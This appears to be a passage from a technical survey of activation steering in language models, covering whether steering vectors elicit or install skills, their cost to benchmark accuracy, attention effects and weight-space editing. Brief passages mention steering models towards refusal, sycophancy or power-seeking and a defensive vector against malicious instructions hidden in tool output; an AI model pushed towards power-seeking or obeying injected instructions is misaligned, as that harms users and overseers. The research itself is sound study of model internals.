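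Even if later layers use the signal to choose moves, the right move differs from problem to problem. In the example, a helpful push would favour 10 × 50 over 6 × 75, but with another target it might have to favour 6 × 75. These differences mostly cancel in a vector averaged over many problems, as the steps between weekdays do. Liu's results fit this explanation, since moving the overthinking activations by the exact difference between the two averages brought only 58% of them closer to the correct ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes an attempt to avoid cancellation by choosing the sign of the push separately for each trial, but this requires knowing the truth in advance, which would make steering unnecessary in practice.

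Liu instead favours the explanation that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Steering along the direction common to all error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. These results count against the idea that correctness is purely a by-product, at least in this model. Liu also notes that 88% of the overthinking vector is shared with errors in general, whereas the refusal vector shares almost nothing with them. This comparison is weaker evidence, because there is no reason to expect refusing a request to resemble a mistake in a medical exam.

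Finally, a good vector might exist that these methods failed to find. AxBench showed how much the choice of vector matters, so failures with probes and differences of means don't rule out a better one. Direct optimisation is a better test because it doesn't depend on how well a vector separates successes from failures. But Nwadike and colleagues trained their optimised vectors on solutions the model had already written. When a search had failed, the vector had to make the model give the correct answer anyway. In the steering tests, it instead had to improve a new search as the model wrote it.

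Liu's one positive result came from replacing the fixed vector with a small trained network that changes each activation in a way that depends on the activation itself. The network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. Because Liu tried so many methods, a p-value of 0.025 is only weak evidence that the gain is real. A more direct test of whether a fixed vector can improve reasoning would be to train the vector by reinforcement learning, applying it from the start of each solution and rewarding correct answers.

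## When steering raises test scores: eliciting a skill versus installing one

Researchers have trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the models' scores rose by more than ten points. Steering therefore does not always fail for capabilities. It may still be true that a vector can elicit a skill the model already has but cannot install one it lacks. That depends on what the successful vectors changed.

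### Vectors that select a task

If a prompt lists a few words with their opposites and then a new word, a language model will usually supply its opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) isolated a signal that identifies the task in such prompts. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the example answers so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. A small set of heads did most to restore the right answers, and these heads mattered across many tasks. The sum of their average outputs for a given task is that task's function vector. Adding it to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt made GPT-J, a long-outdated model, perform the task.

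A function vector can raise a test score even though every question has a different answer, because it specifies only the operation, such as giving a word's opposite. Later layers apply the operation to the word in the prompt, much as they combined a fixed interval with different starting months in the experiments by Arora and colleagues. Giving a word's opposite rather than its French translation is close to a disposition, but a test of opposites would measure the change as a gain in capability.

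The model certainly had the skill beforehand, because the averages come only from prompts on which it already succeeds (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025). That paper extends the method from worked examples to other prompts, such as instructions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds similar vectors without the search over heads, by measuring how far each head's output on a task differs from its predicted average.

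Truthfulness steering, another early method, also relies on knowledge the model already has. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues (2023) used questions with answers labelled true or false to find attention heads and directions associated with correct statements. They then shifted the activations of three early open models, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, along those directions during generation. The shift is the same for every question and contains none of the answers, so if accuracy improves, the facts must already be in the model. If the test counts declining to answer as truthful, a truthfulness score could also rise because the model declines more often.

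### Small gains from correct and incorrect examples

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, tried to find a direction for reasoning. They used two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, all small and old. They recorded activations on correctly solved problems as positive examples, and on either wrong answers or strings of 75 random letters as negative ones. A contrast with random letters probably encodes much more than good reasoning. They took the first principal component of the differences and added it at the middle layer.

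The Pythia models improved slightly at completing sentences such as "John gave the groceries to" with the right name. Mistral improved on simple deductions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A vector derived from the deduction problems improved its GSM8K results about as much as one derived from GSM8K. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Mistral added 2 and ½ to get 2.5 without steering, but with steering it first wrote that half of 2 is 1 and then reached the correct total of 3. On another problem, which Mistral had answered correctly without steering, steering with the opposite sign made it take 30% off 180 and get 120 instead of 126.

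The gain on GSM8K came at a negative coefficient. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so this need not mean that the model did better when pushed away from good reasoning. But accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the coefficient changed, and Højer and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of problems to choose the best setting. Some of the gain at the best coefficient is therefore probably luck.

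The experiment also cannot test whether steering installs skills. Højer and colleagues argue that we should not expect a vector made from a model's own activations to help with a task the model cannot adequately solve. They left the deduction and mathematics tasks out of the Pythia results because those models were too weak at them.

### Vectors trained to produce correct answers

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, optimised vectors on the correctness of new answers, which the ChainSearch puzzle experiments had not done. Their method samples 16 answers to each problem, gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. Training adjusts the vector so that answers with positive scores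 become more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The same group had earlier found that a set of such vectors, one for each layer, could match the performance of full fine-tuning. In the new study, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only one layer at a time. At most layers, the vector improved scores on six mathematics tests. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully fine-tuned model.

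A vector added at the end of the network can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, because no later layer processes it. This one mainly raised the score of "To" as the first word of the answer. When the researchers started each answer with "To" instead of adding the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. That is about 75% of the vector's gain, which must therefore have been around 14 points.

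The word "To" contains no mathematics, but it probably leads into a sentence such as "To find the total, we first…", and the model then writes out a solution it could already have written. This explains most of the last-layer vector's effect, but not everything that training can achieve. If the vector closes a little over half of the gap and the opening word accounts for three quarters of that, the word accounts for roughly 40% of the gap.

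A vector at the second-to-last layer did better than one at the last. Besides "To", it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", and line breaks and Python comment marks over continuing the sentence. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may stop the model from finishing too early. They could not reduce the vectors at earlier layers to a few favoured words, and those vectors may have more complicated effects. Two further vectors, constrained during training to be perpendicular to the original ones at layers 14 and 15, did not perform as well, so the choice of direction mattered, at least in this case.

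The models chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they sometimes picked a poor one. When the researchers made the model always take the most probable token, several single-layer vectors did as well as vectors at every layer. More extensive training therefore helped partly by making the model's choices less random, and some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics.

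The results were weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. The vector made the model more likely to open with "Step", but starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector when the model always took the most probable token. The vector acts on every token, so it may also disturb later steps.

Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the ordinary 7-billion-parameter base model 74% of its gain, but they made its instruction-tuned version worse. This last result makes more sense if the vectors correct habits that differ between the models than if they contain a portable mathematical skill.

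### Vectors that need a reasoning model's timing

A model may need to plan at one point in a solution and check its work at another, but a fixed vector added at every token steers it the same way at both points. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds hybrids that use a reasoning model to determine when to steer a base model.

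They first used a sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, then optimised one vector for each kind in the base model. In the hybrid, both models predict the next token, and a vector is added to the base model only when their predictions differ. The reasoning model's activation determines which vector to add, and a small trained network sets the coefficient. The base model then generates the token.

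The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid recovers:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for the same 32-billion-parameter base model paired with two reasoning models. One was trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, and the other by distillation, or imitating a stronger model's written solutions.

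| | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Hybrid | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| Reasoning model | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Gap recovered | 20.7 / 34.7 = 60% | 5.4 / 36.5 = 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but their detailed scores average about 8% for the four purely distilled models. The average rises to 11% if it leaves out one of the tests or includes a model trained by both methods. Both figures are far below the 76% for reinforcement learning.

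The average of 76% is high partly because the smallest models had little to recover. For the pair with half a billion parameters, reinforcement learning had raised the MATH500 score by only 9.3 points, and the hybrid recovered 95% of that gain. On competition mathematics, the hybrids with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered between 49% and 60%. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is also the fairest, because the two reasoning models shared a base model and had similar final scores. By contrast, at 1.5 billion, the distilled model scored 93.4% on MATH500 and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored only 58.6%.

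Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They support this with control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for these models. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids perform worse than the base models.

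These controls establish that the vectors and their timing both matter, but the timing comes from a model that is better at the problem. The hybrids for models trained by reinforcement learning steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions cannot convey the right answers. In principle they could, because thirty choices among 15 vectors carry up to 30 × log₂ 15 ≈ 117 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only 10. This is unlikely, since nobody trained the reasoning model to encode answers this way. A more plausible concern is that the two models disagree just where the base model is about to make a mistake. The timing would then provide information about the specific problem, which a fixed vector does not contain.

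### A direction that the base model does not act on

Backtracking, or abandoning one approach to try another, is one of the habits that distinguish reasoning models from base models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it was already present before reasoning training. They compared a base Llama model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

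The researchers ran both models on the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. For each model, they averaged the activations shortly before backtracking steps, typically near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over all sentences. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tried.

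This direction therefore existed before distillation, which created or strengthened the model's response to it. In the earlier approximation, where a small push changes a behaviour by αg·v, fine-tuning left v much the same and changed g, the sensitivity of the later layers. Venhoff and colleagues, whose hybrid recovered almost none of the gap for this same pair of models, explain such failures by saying that distillation installs new reasoning steps. This result complicates their explanation, because at least part of this step, the direction, was already present.

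The evidence is limited because Ward and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which measures habit, not accuracy. Adding random noise also increased the count, though less than the vector did. The direction is active throughout ordinary text and does not reliably indicate when the model will backtrack, so it is probably one of several signals involved.

### How breaking a loop raised mathematics scores

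A reasoning model that never finishes its reasoning will fail a math test even if it is good at math. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its weights without training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat itself endlessly, and the share of its answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1% after the edit.

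Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and computed a difference of means from them. This gave a loop direction u of length 1. It then edited two layers that add their outputs to the residual stream. Each output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of a weight matrix, and Astra changed selected columns w by the rule

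w′ = w − α(u·w)u

If a column pushes the activations by 2 along u, α = 1 removes the push and α = 6 turns it into a push of −10. Astra used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer. In preliminary tests, these settings raised accuracy from about 9% to 55%, while changing all the columns along a random direction gave only 12.5%.

The direction u is the same at every token, but the size of the push depends on how active the edited columns are. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, ZhiW (2026) argues that this makes the edit a form of activation steering whose strength varies with context.

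Other results suggest that even constant vectors can produce much of the gain in accuracy. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned a small number of weights in the same model on its own correct solutions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training concentrated the changes on weights that multiply nearly constant numbers, so these weights add nearly the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those weights.

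There is good independent evidence that the unedited model already had the mathematical skill. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which that model scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode switched off, as it is by default. The edit therefore only brought the reasoning mode up to the level of the model's ordinary answers. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This comparison fits the weaker rule but isn't a very severe test of it, because Gemma is also a much smaller model.

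Removing the obstacle can still raise a model's score above its usual level. When Syed combined Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the gradient edit, accuracy reached 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit alone, and the model used half as many tokens. No edit added a mathematical method, but the model seems to score higher when it finishes its reasoning than when it answers quickly.

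### Steering agents between failure and success

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, applied the difference between success and failure to agents, which are models that act over many steps. Their four test environments included simulated household tasks and online shopping. They compared activations from successful and failed attempts at the same past task, so that differences in task difficulty would not affect the comparison. When there were too few successes, they compared the useful steps in a failed attempt with its repeated commands and invalid actions.

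For a new task, the system retrieves the most similar past tasks, computes a vector from their contrasts and adds it at every step. The table gives the average score over the four environments.

| Method | MiniCPM3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of past tasks | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One vector for all tasks (contrastive activation addition) | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Vector from similar tasks | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
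| Written workflow from past tasks | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Vector and workflow together | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

A single vector for all tasks lowered the scores of all three models. Another fixed vector, computed differently, raised the average scores of two models by one or two points and lowered the third model's by two. Vectors from similar tasks did better than both, which suggests that much of the difference between success and failure is specific to the kind of task. Written instructions did better still on average.

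The agents completed more tasks, which suggests a gain in capability. On the household tasks, Qwen3 8B's success rate rose from 39.6% to 56.7%. But Zhao and colleagues defined bad steps partly by repetition, so some of the gain may come from breaking loops, as in the small Qwen model, and some from avoiding invalid commands. The total scores do not separate these effects from better planning.

### How to tell eliciting from installing

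The weaker rule cannot be tested if the only evidence for a hidden skill is that a vector brought it out, because every success would count as eliciting the skill and every failure as proof that it was missing. Venhoff and colleagues come close to this circular reasoning when they infer from the failure of their vectors that distillation installs new reasoning steps, although they acknowledge that poor optimisation could also explain the result. To avoid this, researchers have to establish whether the model has the skill before they steer it.

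One way is to let the unsteered model try many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A single success does not show that the model has the skill, because guessing also succeeds eventually. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. The test therefore needs problems with many possible answers, and a success rate well above that of guessing. For the distilled models, researchers could sample the base model many times and check whether it ever produces the reasoning steps that distillation is supposed to have installed.

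Another way to check whether the model already has a skill is to look for a trigger that brings the skill out but contains no information about the task. Starting an answer with "To" qualifies, and so does switching off the long reasoning mode. A prompt that explains a method or gives worked examples does not, because the model might learn the method from the prompt.

By these standards, the rule does well on the cases that researchers have checked independently of steering. Function vectors come from prompts that the model already answers correctly, an opening word reproduces most of the gain from the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the looping model could do the mathematics in its other mode. Researchers have not yet tested the rule on the other gains from reinforcement learning or on the agents.

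Steering can fail to elicit a skill even when the model has it, as happened with Liu's medical questions and with Marie Curie. Where steering did help, the same change, such as starting a worked solution or leaving a loop, was useful on very many problems. The mistakes on the medical questions may not have had a common fix like this.

Researchers also haven't proven that vectors can never install anything. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 8 kilobytes, about as much as a three-page letter. If one of the sentence vectors that Subramani and colleagues found for GPT-2 had encoded a fact new to the model, it would in a narrow sense have supplied that fact. A skill is harder to install because it has to produce the right output for inputs that were not part of the training.

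Hewitt's direction steers for four tasks at four strengths, but the model could already do all four tasks, so this result does not show whether steering can install a skill or only elicit one.

A direct test would use something that the model cannot have learned. A researcher could pair 50 words with 50 others at random and optimise a vector to make the model give each word's partner. Specifying one of the 50! possible pairings takes about 214 bits, far less than the vector can hold. If the vector succeeded without the pairs in the prompt, it would have installed a small piece of knowledge. To test for a skill, the researcher could invent a rule, check by repeated sampling that the model does not already follow it, and try the vector on new inputs. Fine-tuning the weights on the same examples would show whether the model could learn the rule from them.

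The closest existing evidence is the counting task in *Beyond Owls*, where fine-tuning generalised slightly to larger counts and steering did not. That favours the weaker rule, but it is only one task, and fine-tuning did not do well either.

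## What steering costs, and why removing a skill is easier

Because features overlap, a vector meant to change a disposition can also damage skills. A model steered towards agreeableness, for example, may get worse at arithmetic. Bas and Novak found that steered answers were much less relevant and coherent, but tests with known answers measure lost skill more directly.

### Choosing a strength under a limit on losses

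Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strongest steering that keeps such losses within a set limit. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. It tested each behaviour in both directions, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. A scan of all layers with coefficients of −1 and 1 picked out a promising region. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at nine neighbouring layers and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. Only then did capabilities come in, through three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The chosen coefficient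 is the one that achieves

the largest gain in behaviour, subject to L(α) ≥ −ε on all three benchmarks

Here L(α) is the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy, and ε is the permitted loss. If no nonzero coefficient qualifies, α is zero and the model is not steered. Raj calls the largest gains available at each permitted loss a behaviour-capability frontier. Raj then fixed all the settings and tested them on new questions.

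| Permitted loss | Cases with a non-zero coefficient | Passed on both behaviour and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the data used to choose the settings and 12.4 points on new questions, so its effect on behaviour was stable. Most failures at the 1-point limit came from the benchmarks, but that limit may be too strict for the sample size. If steering turns 4% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is √(0.08/1,500), or about 0.7 points. The lower bound on the change is then more than a point below zero, so the setting fails even though it is harmless.

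Losses were larger on tests not used in the selection. With the settings for the 3-point limit, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, so the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question needs a single decision, while a GSM8K solution needs many correct steps in a row. If steering adds a 1% risk of error to each of ten steps, accuracy on any single step falls by only one percentage point, but about 10% of otherwise correct solutions will fail (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096).

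### Whether the direction matters

Raj also compared the steering vectors with three kinds of control vector: random vectors of the same length, vectors made from the same contrast pairs with the positive and negative labels swapped at random, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did, measured by KL divergence. All three kinds had an average effect on behaviour close to zero.

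A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is a weak control, because the model may be much less sensitive to it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) approximates the KL divergence caused by adding a small multiple cv of a vector v as ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction.

Shuffling the labels has a different weakness, because the shuffled vector can still resemble the real one. In a test on Qwen3 14B, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and their cosines with it were all above 0.8. Using more pairs does not solve this, because random signs shrink the whole vector and its component along the real direction at the same rate, so the typical cosine stays about the same.

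Raj's controls measured only the change in behaviour, so they don't show whether the loss of accuracy also depends on the vector's direction. *CounterSteer* (2026) gives some evidence that much of the loss does not. It describes a fitted vector that makes models ignore malicious instructions hidden in tool output. Two random vectors of matched size reduced performance on legitimate tasks more than the fitted vector did.

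### Feature steering and the price of prompting

Losses can be much larger when nobody limits them. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a description such as "be funny" into changes to several sparse-autoencoder features. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

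| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompted | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompted | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

The drop in accuracy depended on the style. On the smaller model, accuracy was 60.8% with steering towards concise answers but 24.7% with steering towards educational and accessible ones, which is no better than guessing among four options. Some of these errors may not reflect lost knowledge, since Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model never gave it in the required format.

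They conclude that the steering mechanism causes the damage, not the requested behaviour, because prompts for the same behaviours did no harm. But the prompts hardly changed behaviour, especially on the larger model, so their harmlessness doesn't show that the behaviour itself is harmless. Prompts that do change behaviour can also lower accuracy. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompting for various concepts lowered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on a small version of MMLU from 74.0% to 62.1%.

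Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made a fairer comparison by varying the strength of each adjustable method. They tested 23 methods on two small Gemma 2 models and averaged 11 side effects on language quality, capabilities, safety and reliability. Some activation methods expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting, but all of those caused more side effects overall. Steering is therefore still useful to someone who will accept the additional side effects. A few low-strength settings improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. This suggests that side effects sometimes depend on the direction, even if much of the damage at high strength does not.

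### How an added vector redirects attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace some of the damage to attention. An attention head computes a vector called a query for the current token and another, called a key, for each token it can attend to. Token j receives the score

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

where q is the query, kⱼ is the key and d is the number of dimensions in the head. The head then divides its attention among the tokens in proportion to exp(sⱼ) and passes on a weighted average of their information.

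Luo and colleagues studied steering that adds λr to the queries, where r is a difference of means and λ is the coefficient. Each score then becomes

sⱼ + λ r·kⱼ / √d

The value of r·kⱼ usually differs between tokens, which shifts attention from some tokens to others. If it were the same for every token, the division of attention would not change.

Suppose a mathematics problem includes a price. An attention head gives the price a score of 4 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0, so the price receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 20), or 73%, of the attention. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the others by 1, its share falls to e³/(e³ + 20e), or 27%. The later layers then receive much less information about the price. Luo and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in a model steered towards power-seeking, whose answer incorrectly stated that a problem did not give the cost of a pizza.

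In ordinary prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and this effect grew with λ. Preventing every change in attention would avoid the damage, but it would also block the steering, which works only by changing attention scores. Even preventing only some of these changes removed most of the intended effect.

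The proposed correction, called SKOP, blocks only the shifts away from focus tokens. It collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and other tokens on a set of ordinary tasks, then finds the few directions that account for 90% of their squared size. If the columns of U are those directions, the corrected vector is

r′ = r − UUᵀr

SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where r would shift the most attention away from the focus tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with power-seeking scored from 1 to 4. The benchmark figures are averages over four steering targets.

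| Measure | Unsteered | Query steering | Query steering with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Truthfulness | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| HellaSwag | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |

SKOP kept almost all of the intended change and recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a separate test, the part of the vector that SKOP removes caused most of the losses, while the rest produced most of the intended change. This is good evidence that redirected attention caused the losses here. However, the losses without SKOP are unusually large because Luo and colleagues chose λ to maximise the target behaviour, without limiting how much accuracy was lost.

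The correction also helped when the model had to find a fact in a 16,000-token text. Retrieval accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

Other studies mostly add steering vectors to the residual stream, where they change queries, keys, the information that attention passes on, and the input to each layer's small network. The calculation for queries covers only part of these effects. Changing a disposition can also lower accuracy in ways other than redirecting attention. Fine-tuning with LoRA for the same behaviours, with no steering vector, reduced the GSM8K score to 29.0%.

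### Lowering a skill on purpose

If steering damages skills by accident, people might also use it to remove dangerous ones deliberately. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tried this with coding ability in Llama 2 7B Chat, an outdated model. They averaged its activations on 5,000 samples each of ordinary text and code, then steered it by adding the text average and subtracting the code average. They compared how often the steered and unsteered models ranked the correct next token as most probable.

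Steering at layer 15 could reduce accuracy by 10% on code and only 3% on text. A stronger setting reduced them by 40% and 20%. The control vectors contained the same numbers in shuffled order, which kept the size of the push but changed its direction. These shuffled vectors were about as selective as the real vectors at the worse layers. The direction therefore mattered at layer 15, but the model may not have lost the ability to program. A vector that adds text and subtracts code could simply make the model more likely to predict prose, a change in disposition that also lowers its accuracy on code.

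At layer 0, the vector meant to reduce coding ability improved it. Some attention heads suppress a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. Van der Weij and colleagues tentatively suggest that these heads may no longer suppress the right tokens if steering removes the early signs of code, but they did not test this explanation.

The usual result, that harm is easier than improvement, has a simple explanation. Let m be the log-odds of a correct answer. Averaging the earlier approximation over many problems gives

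average change in m ≈ α ḡ·v + ½α² vᵀH̄v

where ḡ and H̄ are the averages of g and H. If each problem needs a different correction, the gradients mostly cancel and the first term is small. The second term has the same sign whether α is positive or negative. It will often be negative in a trained model, because the later layers have adapted to ordinary activations and a push in either direction makes their input less familiar. The same vector can then lower a skill with both signs and raise it with neither. Steering that breaks a loop is an exception, because the same correction helps with many problems.

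### Telling a lost skill from general damage

A drop in a test score is weak evidence that a vector represents the skill, because almost any strong disturbance can stop a model from answering correctly. Getting the model to give a particular new answer is a stricter test. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, applied this test to factual prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They suppressed a small Gemma model's features for one state and amplified those for another. The model then gave the other state's capital in 72.8% of swaps, compared with 0.7% for random sets of features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence on the output.

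Reversing the vector is a useful check, because a vector that controls hallucination should raise the hallucination score in one direction and lower it in the other. In Raj's tests with free text, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4.

When removing a skill, it also helps to remove an equal amount of something else for comparison and to test other skills. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) did both in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, though they removed weights instead of adding a vector. They ranked weights by importance for predicting code and set the top 0.5% to zero, except those that ranked equally high for Wikipedia text. They then compared the model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with its score after removing the same number of other weights of similar sizes.

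| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| Coding weights removed | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% |
| Similar weights removed | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% |

The control rules out the number and size of the removed weights as the explanation. But performance in mathematics also collapsed, so these weights are not specific to coding. They may support something that programs and written calculations both need, such as producing exact symbols in a strict order. Coding was easier to separate from mathematics in a smaller Llama model, where HumanEval also fell to zero but GSM8K fell only from 68.5% to 55.5%.

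Two interventions with opposite effects provide stronger evidence, because they rule out the possibility that one task is just more fragile. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling one group of neurons in Qwen2.5 32B made its explanation of an ageing rubber band ungrammatical but still correct, while disabling another group made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact. This example uses only one question.

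Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested models on judging whether a short argument is valid. They searched for the smallest set of directions that preserves a model's judgements when everything outside it is held at an average value. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3 8B, and one at layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B. Keeping only these directions impaired memory, factual knowledge and multiplication. Removing them reduced the judgements to chance but largely spared the other skills.

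Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret this as evidence of a specialised mechanism for logic. But one or two directions are too few to contain the mechanism, and may represent only its result. Linear probes at about the same depth could classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly. If the direction represents that result, removing it leaves the model answering at chance, while adding a fixed vector along it would push the model towards the same answer for every argument, correcting some answers and making others wrong.

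Removing a direction is also more flexible than adding a vector. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation, removal changes an activation h to h − (u·(h − μ))u. The size and sign of this change depend on the text, so the researcher does not need to know the right value along u for any problem.

### Changing weights instead of activations

Editing a model's weights allows similar flexibility. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔWz to the output. In the simplest case, ΔW = abᵀ, and the layer adds (b·z)a, which is a steering vector a whose coefficient, b·z, varies with the input. If b·z is 2 when a user asks for praise and 0 in a mathematics problem, the edit can change the first answer without changing the second.

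Steering can do some things that weight edits can't. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a layer that outputs x + W₂F(x). Changing W₂ affects only the second term, while steering after the layer acts on the sum. Training weight edits and steering together gave better results than training either alone.

Researchers can also add and subtract directions in weight space. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced task vectors, which are a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, builds a contrast from two of them. One copy of a model learns from answers that show a trait, and another learns from answers that show its opposite. With weights θ⁺ and θ⁻ for the two copies, the steered model has the weights

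θ′ = θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

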